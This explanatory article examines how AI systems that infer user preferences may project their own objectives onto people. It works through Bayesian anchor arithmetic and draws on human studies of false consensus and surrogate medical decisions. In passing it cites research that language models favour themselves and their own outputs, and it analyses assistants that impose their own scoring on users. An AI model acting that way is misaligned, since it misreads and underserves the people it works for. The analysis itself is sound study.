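# Inferring human preferences from an AI's own objectives: how projection arises and what it distorts

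## What it means to infer preferences from an anchor

Preference inference means using a person's choices, ratings, comparisons or other behaviour to estimate what they want. Recommendation engines, chatbots and household robots have to act on such estimates because their users seldom spell out what they want. Recorded behaviour usually fits more than one set of wants, so a system has to start with an assumption about which wants are likely. Some systems, by design or by accident, base that assumption on the goal their developers trained into them, their own current behaviour, or tendencies they picked up early in training. Such a system may attribute its own aims to the people it serves.

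In a hypothetical example, a travel assistant trained to save time has to estimate how much a traveller would pay to avoid a layover. She once paid 40 dollars extra for a nonstop flight, and another time she turned one down that cost 160 dollars extra. If the flights were otherwise alike and she chooses consistently, the most she would pay is between 40 and 160 dollars. Her bookings don't show whether she would pay 140 dollars, so the assistant has to rely on something else to decide whether to book a nonstop flight at that price.

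### Prior, likelihood, posterior, anchor

Bayes' rule, the standard account of how to revise a belief in the light of evidence, divides the assistant's problem into parts. The prior is how probable the assistant considers each possible price before it looks at the bookings. The likelihood is how probable those bookings would be if a given price were really hers. A traveller who values a missed layover at 20 dollars would hardly have paid 40, so the likelihood at 20 is low, whereas 60 and 140 account for her choices equally well. Multiplying prior by likelihood for every possible price, and rescaling so that the results add up to one, gives the posterior, which is the assistant's belief after the evidence:

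P(price | bookings) ∝ P(bookings | price) × P(price)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". When she books again, the old posterior serves as the new prior.

An anchor is the point that draws an estimate towards itself when evidence is limited, or when a training penalty holds the system near it. Suppose an assistant's own scoring rule values avoiding a layover at 150 dollars, and the assistant expects the traveller to feel much the same. The traveller's bookings fit any value between 40 and 160 dollars, so the prior determines the estimate, which comes out near 150. An assistant that began with all values equally likely would estimate 100, the middle of the range. The first assistant would book the 140-dollar nonstop and the second would not, even though they have the same evidence. Self-anchoring is the use of the AI's own objective, behaviour or dispositions as the anchor. The anchor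 weight is the share of the final estimate that comes from the anchor.

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) describes a test very like this one, in which language models acted as booking assistants for 624 simulated travellers. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights, which differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and cost, and then learned which one the traveller had picked. The researchers compared the models with a "Bayesian Assistant", a program that started by treating every set of tastes as equally likely and applied Bayes' rule exactly. It reached 81% accuracy by the last round, according to *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), a summary by two of the researchers. The language models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini, did considerably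 worse, and most hardly improved after the first round.

The models also had their own priors. Asked about a user's tastes before seeing any choices, Gemini 1.5 Pro mostly expected a preference for cheap, short and early flights, which is plausibly what most flyers want. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, mostly answered "no preference" but expected a moderate preference for fewer stops. Qiu and colleagues point out that the prior a model reports may not match the one it acts on. Gemma did worse with travellers whose tastes were further from its reported prior. The Bayesian Assistant's performance also fell with these travellers, but far less steeply. In one example with an unusual traveller, both began badly. The Bayesian Assistant came close to the right tastes within a few rounds, while Gemma kept giving high probability to tastes that the traveller's choices had already ruled out.

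Starting from a poor anchor and failing to move off it are therefore separate faults, and the failure to move does more lasting damage. Training can correct that failure, at least here. After training on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses, Gemma was about as insensitive to distance from the prior as the Bayesian Assistant. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) recovered approximations of the prior and posterior from the retrained Gemma's middle layers, but found almost no trace of them in an untrained copy.

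### Where systems infer preferences

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function gives each outcome a number for how much somebody wants it; the traveller's would subtract some number of dollars for each layover. An IRL algorithm also needs a behavioural model, an assumption that links a person's preferences to what the person does (Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*). Usually the assumption is that people pick what is best for them, perhaps with some random error. The algorithm uses it to infer the traveller's preferences from their bookings, although several reward functions will normally fit the same behaviour.

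Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adapts a language model after its initial training. People compare the model's answers, and a reward model learns from these comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. Further training adjusts the language model's policy, the probability it gives each response in each situation, to make high-scoring answers more likely. A KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from an earlier version called the reference model, limits this adjustment.

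Recommender systems choose which videos, products or flights to show a user. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) describes a loop in which users click and buy, the model learns their tastes from the clicks, and its next recommendations shape what they click next. If a booking site mostly shows nonstop flights, its records will mostly contain nonstop bookings, regardless of what customers would have picked from a full list.

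### What "the AI's own objective" can mean

A system's reward is the score it was trained to raise, which for the travel assistant is time saved. Its policy is how it currently behaves, for example proposing the nonstop flight nine times out of ten. Its dispositions are tendencies left over from pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next word across a large body of text. Any of the three can be taken for "the AI's own objective", and they can conflict within a single system. An assistant rewarded for saving time may still assume that everyone wants the cheapest ticket, a shortcut that van Steenkiste and Linzen describe as common in language models without special training.

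Most self-anchored systems anchor on their policy or dispositions. RLHF keeps the new policy close to an old one. A recommender learns from data that its earlier policy helped produce. A language model relies on its own dispositions when it has to guess a stranger's tastes or judge which of two answers people would prefer. None of these systems looks up its own reward and assumes that the user shares it.

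Anchoring on a model's own dispositions has some merit, because they come from text that people wrote. When Qiu and colleagues replaced simulated travellers with real people, the untrained models recommended the right flights well above chance before seeing any of their choices. The anchor helps when users have ordinary tastes, but it makes these early recommendations worse for someone who likes long flights.

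A few small systems do use their own reward to estimate someone else's. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, trained a simulated robot to share a grid with a cat. The robot had learned a value function, an estimate of how much future reward it could expect from any situation. To value the cat's situation, the program swapped the two on the grid and applied the robot's value function to the result. A "selfishness" setting determined how heavily the robot's value was weighted relative to the value imagined for the cat. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often but took longer to learn to survive, because a harmed cat leaves the grid and stops being a danger. The method suits this case because robot and cat are both better off unhurt. Bussmann and colleagues note that many other rewards are specific to one agent or task, and they leave open how a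 system would learn which ones apply to others.

Senadeera, George and colleagues (2023), in *EMOTE*, object that the swap presupposes shared values. They keep the learner's value function but put a translating network in front of it that alters the other agent's situation just enough that the learner would act in it as the other agent did. If the learner wants green pellets and the other agent wants red ones, the network swaps the colours. Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, start from the network weights of an agent trained to collect food, then penalise departures from those weights while the system learns to model an agent whose goal is to reach one edge of the grid. Even with a randomly moving decoy in view, the system learned to imitate the edge-seeking agent and performed almost as well as that agent did. How fast this breaks down as the two agents grow less alike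 is what matters most for a travel assistant, but it is untested.

### Projection, and what it is not

Projection means attributing one's own preferences to another person beyond what the evidence supports. Its best-known human form is the false consensus effect. *The “False Consensus Effect”* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977) defines it as the tendency to see one's own choices as relatively common and the alternatives as uncommon. In one of the paper's studies, 80 Stanford students read about a speeding ticket full of factual errors. Those who would contest the ticket guessed that 48.3% of their peers would do the same, while those who would pay it guessed that only 28.2% would contest it. The effect is the difference between the two groups' guesses, and it appeared even though the contesters underestimated their own share, which was 54%.

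A gap of that kind does not by itself prove bad reasoning. A person belongs to the population in question, so their own taste is a sample of one and gives some evidence about the rest. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, therefore call people biased only when they overestimate how many others share their attitudes. This defence applies less well to the travel assistant, because its developers chose the 150 dollar figure instead of sampling it from travellers. The figure is evidence about this traveller only to the extent that the developers had travellers like her in mind.

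Language models can show the same gap. *People will agree what I think* (Choi, Hong and Kim, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3, LLaMA 2 and Mixtral on the 1977 stories, and each model showed the effect in three stories out of four. When the models chose freely, they gave nearly uniform answers to several of the stories, which left no opposing group to compare. The researchers therefore assigned each model a choice and then asked how many people would agree with it. This measured how a choice written into the prompt affects a model's estimates, which falls well short of showing that a model's own leanings distort its picture of other people.

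Suppose developers decide that an assistant will list nonstop flights first until it has more information about the traveller. This deliberate default is not projection, because the developers are choosing what the assistant does without making a claim about what she wants. It becomes projection if the software later treats her failure to change the default as evidence that she likes nonstop flights.

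Favouring oneself or one's own outputs is a different fault from projection, because it involves no belief about what anyone else wants. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, a 2025 paper, reports that models tended to prefer the name of whichever model they took themselves to be. Similarly, a travel assistant that rates its own itinerary above an equally good one from a human agent is favouring itself, whereas it would be projecting if it assumed that the customer hates layovers because the assistant scores them badly.

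### Other places to start

A neutral, or flat, prior is meant to favour no preference. The Bayesian Assistant used one, and it matched the test because the simulated travellers' tastes were spread evenly over the possibilities. Real tastes are uneven, and most people prefer cheap flights to expensive ones. A flat prior gives both preferences the same initial probability, so the assistant has to use bookings to learn something that is already common knowledge.

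A population prior supplies that common knowledge at the start by estimating it from many people's preferences. *Personalized and situation-aware multimodal route recommendations* (2016) describes a route planner, FAVOUR, that begins with a "mass preference prior" for each class of user and revises it as the individual compares pairs of routes. If travellers like the one in the example typically pay 60 dollars to avoid a layover, the estimate for her starts at 60 dollars. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), a personal assistant learns its starting assumptions from users simulated by a language model. This avoids the need for real users' logs, but the simulating model's dispositions may still shape those assumptions.

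Explicit uncertainty means keeping the whole distribution over possible preferences and using it to decide when to act and when to ask. It changes how the system uses the posterior but still needs a prior, so it can be combined with a neutral or population one. The travel assistant keeps the range from 40 to 160 dollars instead of settling on 150, 100 or 60. It books a nonstop flight that costs 20 dollars extra, passes over one that costs 300, and asks her about one that costs 140. The flight task that Qiu and colleagues adapted, from *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), included a version of this choice. An assistant facing a new set of flights could either guess which one the user wanted or first request another description.

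## How an anchor moves the estimate: the arithmetic

How much an anchor helps or harms an estimate depends on how far it is from the person's actual preference and how much weight it gets. When the preference is a single number, such as the price a traveller would pay to avoid a layover, simple algebra gives the exact relation.

### One number, two sources

Suppose travellers would pay 60 dollars on average to avoid a layover, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around an average) of 45 dollars. The square of the standard deviation is the variance, T. After each trip, the assistant asks one traveller what a nonstop flight would have been worth to her. Her answers vary with mood and tiredness, so each equals her true value plus a random error with variance v. The mean of n answers then has error variance s = v/n, which shrinks as answers accumulate. The assistant combines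 this mean with its anchor:

estimate = (1 − w) × evidence + w × anchor

Here w is the anchor weight. If the assistant assumes that people's values form a bell curve around its anchor with variance T, and the errors in her answers form a bell curve too, Bayes' rule gives

w = s / (s + T)

Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, start from the same weighting to correct inflated results from product tests at Meta. Noisier answers raise the anchor's weight, and a more varied population lowers it. The anchor acts like v/T imaginary answers, so if v is four times T, it counts for as much as four real ones. Walter and Coolen (2016), in *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement*, call the equivalent quantity for yes-or-no data a "pseudocount".

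The estimate can go wrong because her answers are noisy or because the anchor is far from her true value. As long as the noise is unrelated to that distance, the two contributions add:

expected squared error = (1 − w)²s + w²D

D is the expected squared distance from the anchor to the person. *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation* (Zhang, Ham and Jasin, 2026) derives this formula for a firm that uses an old experiment to get a more precise estimate from a new one. There, D is the variance of the old result plus the square of its bias.

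A flat prior sets w to zero and leaves an error of s. Anchoring on the population mean makes D equal to T, and the error simplifies to sT/(s + T), which is always smaller than s.

### How alike the AI and the person have to be

Now suppose the anchor is the AI's own value and, for now, that the AI is drawn from the same population as the traveller, like another passenger. Let r be the correlation between the AI's deviation from the average and the traveller's. At r = 1 the two always deviate in the same direction by the same amount, and at r = 0 they are no more alike than two passengers picked at random. Tastes that nearly everyone shares don't count towards r, so an AI and a traveller who both like cheap flights may still have an r of zero.

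The variance of the difference between two such quantities is T + T − 2rT, so

D = 2T(1 − r)

*The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* (Clifton and Clifton, 2019) applies the same rule to clinical trials, where researchers sometimes subtract a patient's score before treatment from the score afterwards. If the two scores are only weakly correlated, the subtraction adds variance. Self-anchoring has the same weakness, because it adds the AI's quirks to the estimate along with whatever the AI shares with the person. At equal weight, the self is a better anchor than the population mean only if 2T(1 − r) is less than T, that is, if r exceeds 1/2. How often people correlate that strongly with one another is an empirical question.

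A flat prior is much easier to beat. Self-anchoring improves on it if (1 − w)²s + w²D is less than s, which rearranges to D < s(2/w − 1). Putting in w = s/(s + T) gives

D < s + 2T

An AI that really belongs to the population meets this condition even at r = 0, where D is 2T. So even a stranger's taste is useful evidence for an assistant that knows nothing else about people. *Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer's Dilemma* reports a similar Bayesian argument, that even a sample of one should not be ignored.

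An assistant that knows both the population mean and r can do better than either anchor alone by treating itself as one data point:

anchor = population mean + r × (AI's value − population mean)

With a population mean of 60 dollars and an AI value of 100, the anchor is 92 dollars if r is 0.8 and 68 if r is 0.2. D falls to T(1 − r²), which is r²T less than with the population mean alone and (1 − r)²T less than with the AI's value alone, so the combination is never worse than either. Senn, König and Posch (2026), in *Stratification in small randomised clinical trials and analysis of covariance*, describe the same advantage for trials that adjust for a patient's starting score instead of ignoring it or subtracting it in full. They add that the result strictly holds only for large samples, because estimating r reduces precision somewhat. An assistant faces a further difficulty because estimating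 r requires data on how its values compare with those of many people, and those data would also give it a population prior.

### A worked case

Let one unit be 45 dollars, so that T = 1, and let v = 4. With four answers, s = 1 and the standard rule gives an anchor weight of 0.5. The combined anchor gets a higher weight because people's values vary less around it than around the population mean. The last two columns show the results after 100 answers, first if the assistant recalculates w and then if it keeps the weight from four answers.

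| Anchor | D | w at n = 4 | Error at n = 4 | Error at n = 100, w recalculated | Error at n = 100, w unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (flat prior) | – | 0 | 1.0 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Population mean | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.038 | 0.26 |
| AI's own value, r = 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.038 | 0.11 |
| Population mean plus 0.8 × AI's deviation | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.265 | 0.036 | 0.20 |
| AI's own value, 2 units from the population mean | 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.044 | 1.26 |

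Taking square roots turns these errors into dollars. With four answers, the typical error is 45 dollars with no anchor, 32 with the population mean, 27 with a similar AI and 23 with the best combination. Most of the improvement from 27 to 23 dollars comes from changing the weight, since moving the anchor while keeping w at 0.5 would only reduce the squared error from 0.35 to 0.34.

The bottom row describes an assistant whose scoring rule values a missed layover at 150 dollars, two units above the average traveller's 60. Its D is 2² + 1 = 5, where 2² is the squared distance to the average and 1 is the spread of travellers around it. This exceeds the threshold s + 2T, which is 3 here, and the typical error rises to 55 dollars, so the assistant would do better to ignore its own value and use the four answers alone. In general, an AI at distance d from the population mean does worse than it would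 with a flat prior once d² exceeds s + T. With four answers, the cutoff is about 64 dollars from the mean.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a biased source always reduces the expected error if its weight is s/(s + D), however large the bias. For the 150-dollar assistant, that weight is one sixth, which reduces the error to 0.83. But choosing the weight requires knowing D, and an assistant that assumes people resemble it will set D far too low. James–Stein estimation, which sets the amount of shrinkage from the data, guarantees an improvement only when it estimates at least three quantities together. For a single quantity, Zhang and colleagues suggest, among other methods, a statistical test that uses the old data only if their bias appears small.

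### An AI need not be a draw from the population

The favourable results for self-anchoring all rely on r, and using r means assuming that the AI's values vary around the same average as people's. That isn't guaranteed, because developers can give an assistant any scoring rule, and a language model's dispositions depend on its training text and later adjustments.

Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo (2025), in *Synthetic social data*, had six language models answer 15 survey questions about economic views and wellbeing while posing as people from Argentina, China, the United Kingdom and the United States. Of the 90 model averages (one per model per question), 94.4% differed significantly from the human average. One randomly chosen real respondent was closer to the human average than the synthetic data in 47.5% of cases. Two respondents were closer in 60.8%, and 16 in more than 86%.

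By that measure a model was worth roughly one respondent. Like one person's answer, this seems to deserve some weight, but asking the model again mostly repeats its bias, while asking a second person adds new information about the population. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) gives the example of a test question that 40% of students can answer, but that 60% of a model's simulated students get right. With about 18 or more simulated answers, the confidence interval becomes so narrow that it misses the true figure. The paper's solution is to test the model on questions for which human answers exist, and to count only as many simulated answers as possible before the intervals miss too often. An assistant could set its own pseudocount in a similar way, by testing its values against people's rather than relying on the consistency of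 its own answers, which would be a poor guide.

Models also vary less than people do. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compared 15,000 people in five countries with 21 language models and found that people differed widely in the values they preferred in a response, while the models' responses expressed much the same values. Someone badly served by one assistant's anchor may therefore find a similar anchor in the next. According to *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025), models that answer on behalf of a social group consistently overestimate how many of its members hold the main opinion. If an assistant used such estimates to set T, it would set T too low and give its anchor too much weight. With T set at 0.25 when the true value is 1, w rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the 150-dollar assistant's squared error rises from 1.5 to 3.24.

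### Weights that shrink and weights that don't

After 100 answers, s falls to 0.04 under the standard rule, because the anchor counts for 4 answers out of 104. Even the 150-dollar assistant's typical error drops below 10 dollars. Mudd and colleagues prove that when the weight follows this rule, the estimate converges on the true value as data accumulate, wherever the anchor lies. A bad prior is then a temporary problem, though it may last a long time for someone who books only two flights a year.

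If w stays at 0.5, the typical error after 100 answers is still about 50 dollars. Noise in the answers contributes only 0.01 of the squared error of 1.26, and the other 1.25 is w²D, which more answers cannot reduce. A fixed weight does harm even with a good anchor. With the population mean as the anchor and w fixed at 0.5, the squared error is 0.26, more than six times that of using the answers alone. The strength of the KL penalty in RLHF can act as a fixed weight.

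The untrained language models in the flight-booking test behaved somewhat like systems with a fixed weight. Qiu and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B recommended the right flight 37% of the time after one round and 37% after five, and did no better after thirty. Guessing would have given 33%. The Bayesian Assistant was right 58% of the time after one round and kept improving. A fixed anchor is probably not the whole explanation, because Gemma evidently had trouble turning known tastes into choices as well as learning them. When the researchers gave it the Bayesian Assistant's best description of the user's tastes, its direct recommendations were still right only 38% of the time.

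How much training corrected this depended on what the model was trained on. Tsvilodub and colleagues measured how often Gemma's recommendations matched the Bayesian Assistant's. The untrained model matched at close to the chance rate of one in three. A version trained on the users' actual choices matched 69% of the time, and one trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses matched 84% of the time. People may have both kinds of anchor at once. *Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning* distinguishes a starting assumption about others, which evidence can revise, from a persistent bias in the choices people make for them.

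### What the anchor distorts

On average, a self-anchored estimate misses the person's true value by w times the distance between that value and the AI's own. With four answers, the 150-dollar assistant will on average estimate 105 dollars for a traveller whose true value is 60 dollars. These errors do not cancel across customers, because most travellers' values fall on the same side of the assistant's. An airline that averaged these estimates to plan routes would think the average customer would pay 105 dollars to avoid a layover, and it would schedule too many nonstop flights.

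The error is largest for the people least like the AI. Replacing D with one person's squared distance from the anchor gives that person's expected error. For a traveller who shares the assistant's value of 150 dollars, the typical error is 23 dollars. It rises to 32 dollars at a true value of 105, 50 at 60, and 71 at 15. The anchor reduces the error for travellers with true values between about 72 and 228 dollars. If travellers' values follow a bell curve, 39% of travellers fall in that range, even though the anchor is harmful on average. A company that tested the assistant mainly on hurried business travellers could easily conclude that its anchor worked well.

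Mudd and colleagues point out that with a fixed prior variance, the pull grows in proportion to the distance, without limit. They propose widening the prior when the evidence is far from the anchor. If an executive's four answers average 330 dollars, the ordinary rule would lower the estimate by 90 dollars, to 240, while their formula would lower it by only 34, to 296. They checked the method on 167 product tests that Meta had run a second time, comparing each estimate with the repeat result. The average error was 1.280 thousandths with no anchor, 1.121 with the ordinary rule and 1.012 with their formula.

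An anchor also makes people look more alike than they are. At a weight of 0.5, two travellers whose true values are 90 dollars apart will get estimates that are 45 dollars apart on average. Across all travellers, the estimates have a standard deviation of 32 dollars instead of the true 45. Anchoring on the population mean compresses differences as much as anchoring on the self does at the same weight. *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) describes a method called constrained Bayes, which spreads the estimates out until their variance matches that of the true values. This describes the group better but makes the estimates for individual members less accurate. In the worked case with the population mean as anchor, the expected squared error would rise from 0.5 to 0.59.

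The assistant will also be too confident. Under the standard rule it calculates its uncertainty as sT/(s + T), which depends on neither the anchor's position nor the traveller's answers. The assistant anchored at 150 dollars therefore expects a typical error of 32 dollars when the true figure is 55. If everything follows bell curves, its 95% intervals contain the true value for only about 71% of travellers. When a traveller's answers average 60 dollars, this assistant should doubt its anchor, but the rule averages the two figures and estimates 105. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) calls this an "undesirable compromise", because the result agrees with neither the prior nor the data. Walter and Coolen write that averaging out such a conflict gives "a false sense of certainty".

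Walter and Coolen recommend using a set of priors of different strengths and reporting the range of estimates they produce. Suppose the assistant gives its 150-dollar anchor the weight of anywhere from one to eight answers. If the traveller's four answers average 150 dollars, every prior in the set gives an estimate of 150. If they average 60, the estimates run from 78 to 120 dollars, and this wide range is a sign that the anchor and the evidence disagree.

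None of this helps with a preference the assistant has never observed. With no answers, w is 1 and the estimate is the anchor itself. After 100 answers about layovers, the assistant may know her price for avoiding them to within 10 dollars and still have only its own scoring rule for overnight flights. If that rule's value for overnight flights is also two units from the average, the typical error is about 100 dollars, compared with 45 if the assistant used the population mean. Her answers about layovers can improve the guess only if the assistant has learned which tastes tend to go together, for example that people who pay to avoid layovers also pay to avoid flying overnight. Testing the assistant on her past bookings won't reveal the problem, because they include no choice between a day flight and a night flight.

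## What studies of people show about using oneself as a guide

Someone ordering lunch for a new colleague knows little about the colleague's tastes but a lot about their own. Psychologists have studied since at least the 1970s how people guess in situations like this, and they disagree about whether using oneself as a guide is a mistake.

### The dispute over false consensus

Ross, Greene and House treated the false consensus effect as an error. Their two groups of students differed by 20 percentage points in their estimates of the share of people who would contest a ticket, so they could not both be right.

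The psychologist Robyn Dawes (1989) objected that people who reason well will also disagree in this way. Suppose a student knows nothing about her peers, so that every share of contesters from 0 to 100% seems equally likely to her. Her own decision to contest is then a sample of one, and Bayes' rule gives her best estimate:

estimated share = (contesters seen + 1) / (people seen + 2) = (1 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 2/3

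A student who would pay has a sample of one person, himself, and no contesters, so he estimates that 1/3 of students would contest. That is 33 points below the estimate of a student who would contest, a wider gap than the one between the Stanford students. But the Stanford students knew other things about their peers, which should have narrowed their gap, so its size alone doesn't show whether they relied on themselves too much. Stephen Hoch (1987) instead judged projection by its accuracy. If a person's own opinion is a good clue to other people's, someone who ignores it will guess worse.

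Krueger and Clement tested how much weight people give to their own answers when estimating how others would answer. A Bayesian would give her own answer the same weight as that of another person picked at random. The participants' estimates followed their own answers more closely than someone else's. People have good reason to project, but they seem to do it more than they should.

### Guessing a stranger's snacks

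In *Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning*, Tarantola, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) measured how much using one's own preferences as a guide helps or hurts learning as evidence comes in. They had 31 hungry people bid on snacks and then learn which snack a randomly assigned earlier participant had picked from each of 20 pairs. Each pair came up 30 times, making 600 trials. After each guess, the screen showed an answer that was right 80% of the time.

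The researchers modelled a participant's first belief that the partner had picked snack A over snack B as

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔv))

Δv is how much more the participant bid for A than for B, and β is how strongly their own taste affects the initial belief. If β is zero, that belief is 50%, a neutral prior. If βΔv is 1, it is 73%. Bayes' rule then revises the belief after each answer.

A prior like this weakens as answers accumulate. Yet in the last ten rounds, when their performance had stopped improving, participants still made more errors on pairs where their partner's taste differed from their own. The best-fitting model therefore included a second influence, on the choice itself. In this model, noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold for one snack or the other, and it starts closer to the threshold for the snack the participant liked. Someone who loved chocolate would be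 more likely to choose it by mistake, even after learning that her partner preferred sweetcorn.

Part of what looks like projection in this task may be a pull towards things one likes rather than a belief about the partner. Another 30 people did the same task without knowing that the answers were somebody's preferences, and their own tastes influenced them in much the same way.

Tarantola and colleagues tested whether either influence helps by simulating each of the 61 participants learning the tastes of every other, and comparing the results with those of a neutral learner. The best self-influenced prior improved accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on the first trial, but the benefit almost vanished once learning levelled off, so the average gain over the whole task was only 0.46 points. The best tilt in choice added 1.2 points on the first trial and about 0.2 points at the end. The tilt kept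 helping because the simulated learners, like people, made random slips, and a slip towards one's own favourite is right more often than a random one. Combining the two influences gave the largest average gain, 0.71 points.

The gain was 0.69 points when the strength of influence was set to the level estimated from real participants. It rose to 1.8 points when the researchers made the feedback right only 60% of the time, which fits the general rule that an anchor matters more when the evidence is poor. But when they replaced the real preferences with random ones, relying on oneself made performance worse. They also calculated how much self-reliance would help a learner who didn't know whether the preferences were real or random. The participants' actual level of self-reliance was among the best they tried, as long as the chance that one's own tastes were useless was between 5% and 37%.

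People also know something about which snacks are popular. In these experiments, 90% of participants bid more for a Twix than for Polo Fruits, but they were split almost evenly between a Bounty bar and sweetcorn. People who knew they were guessing a partner's choices made better first guesses than those who didn't, apparently because they took popularity into account. Adding a term for popularity to the exponent in the formula improved the model's predictions for the people who knew, but barely improved them for those who didn't.

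The first trials in both experiments allow a rough comparison of the possible starting points. Leaving out ties, the participant's own favourite was the right answer in 59% of cases and the more popular snack in 63%, compared with 50% for a random guess. A participant's own taste was thus a fair guide to a stranger's, largely because it was often the popular taste, but popularity was a slightly better guide.

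### Why one person's attitude is evidence about another's

Devaine and Daunizeau (2017), in *Learning about and from others' prudence, impatience or laziness*, derive the false consensus effect from assumptions about how people acquire their attitudes. They suppose that any environment has a best way to trade reward against delay, effort or risk, but that nobody knows exactly what it is. Each person is born with a leaning, and experience then gives them a noisy signal of what works. Their attitude is a weighted average of the two. Since other people's experience comes from the same environment, a person's own attitude says something about theirs. The best first guess about another person is

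first guess = (g × own attitude + e × average inborn leaning) / (g + e)

Here g is the variance of a person's inborn prior, which is large if the leaning is weak, and e is the variance of the errors in experience. The formula has the same form as the one for the combined anchor, with g/(g + e) in place of the correlation r. If experience is reliable and inborn leanings are weak, the first guess is close to one's own attitude, and strong projection is the best policy. One's own attitude is weak evidence of anyone else's when experience is unreliable.

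The case for using oneself as a guide to others depends heavily on the assumption that one attitude is best for everybody. A surgeon and a retired person may have good reasons to treat physical effort differently, so neither would be a good guide to the other, however well each has learned from experience.

In Devaine and Daunizeau's experiment, 56 participants made choices such as whether to take a small payment in three days or a larger one months later, and whether to give a hand grip an easy or a hard squeeze for different sums. They then predicted choices that were supposedly made by an earlier participant but actually came from a program. The program's attitude to things like delay and effort either matched or differed from their own. Participants predicted a matching program more accurately over the first five predictions, but Devaine and Daunizeau found no difference by the last five.

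The lasting effect in the snack experiment doesn't necessarily contradict this. The matching and differing programs chose consistently, and participants always saw the true choice, whereas the snack feedback was wrong one time in five. A lasting effect as small as the one in the snack experiment would also be hard to detect in five trials.

Devaine and Daunizeau's model also suggests how a starting assumption can persist despite contrary evidence. Their simulated learner estimates both a person's attitude and how erratic that person's choices are. A surprising choice may mean that the attitude differs from the learner's first guess, or that the person chose carelessly. The further the person's attitude lies from that first guess, the more of their behaviour the learner attributes to carelessness, so its estimate stays too close to that guess. An AI built this way would wrongly judge users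 with unusual preferences to be inconsistent.

People also go back to using themselves as a starting point after learning about others. In *Social learning dynamically shapes moral decision-making by biasing subjective valuation*, Benistant, Guigon and colleagues (2026) scanned the brains of 32 people playing a game in which misreporting a die roll paid more than honesty. Participants made 50 predictions about whether members of one group had cheated, then 50 about another group. They did not know that the researchers had simulated both groups and made one honest and the other dishonest.

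When predicting the second group, participants could have started from their own attitude to cheating, from what they had learned about the first group, or from a mixture of the two. A model that started from their own attitude for both groups matched their predictions best. The researchers estimated a 0.986 probability that this model was the most common one among people, after allowing for chance differences. This result describes how people predict, which may not be the most accurate way to predict. In this game, though, starting from oneself was probably sensible. Participants cheated on 55% of their own early trials, which put them, on average, between the two groups, and the first group was a poor guide to the second.

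### Predicting what a patient would want

When a patient can no longer make decisions, doctors in most US states turn to a surrogate, usually a close relative, who is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. To test surrogates, researchers ask patients about hypothetical situations, such as whether they would want to be resuscitated during a coma, and separately ask their relatives to predict the answers.

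*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) reviewed 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and found that surrogates correctly predicted patients' wishes about 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen did no better than relatives assigned by law, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy.

Projection accounts for some of the errors surrogates make when they predict which life-sustaining treatments a patient would want. Fagerlin and colleagues (2001), in *Projection in surrogate decisions about life-sustaining medical treatments*, found that surrogates' predictions were closer to their own wishes than to the patient's. But predictions that matched the surrogate's own wishes were right more often than those that didn't, so telling surrogates to ignore what they would want for themselves could make their predictions worse.

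In *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues (2019) measured how well people predict a relative's views once their own views are accounted for. In 90 pairs of spouses, siblings, or parents and children, each person ranked 47 statements about the end of life by importance, then ranked them again as they thought the other would. The predicted rankings had an average correlation of 0.68 with the predictor's own ranking and 0.42 with the relative's. After the researchers adjusted for the predictor's own views, the correlation with the relative's ranking fell to 0.26.

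If these averages behave like one set of correlations, two relatives' own rankings correlate at about 0.36. A participant who submitted their own ranking as the prediction would then have done almost as well as one who tried to think like their relative. The participants didn't seem to notice how little this effort added, as their average confidence in making decisions for the other person was 3.35 out of 4.

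Surrogates can also choose differently from how they predict the patient would choose. *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* summarises research which found that people expect others to take risks much like their own, but choose more cautiously for them. Surrogates' own values and assumptions about life with dementia also appear to affect what they recommend for patients with the disease, according to Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026).

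Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, compared how well surrogates and a simple rule predict patients' treatment preferences. The rule, based on American opinion surveys, predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and otherwise does not want it. It uses no information about the individual patient. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates in 78.4%. Both figures exceed the 68% overall accuracy that a 2006 review found for surrogates, probably because these scenarios were easier.

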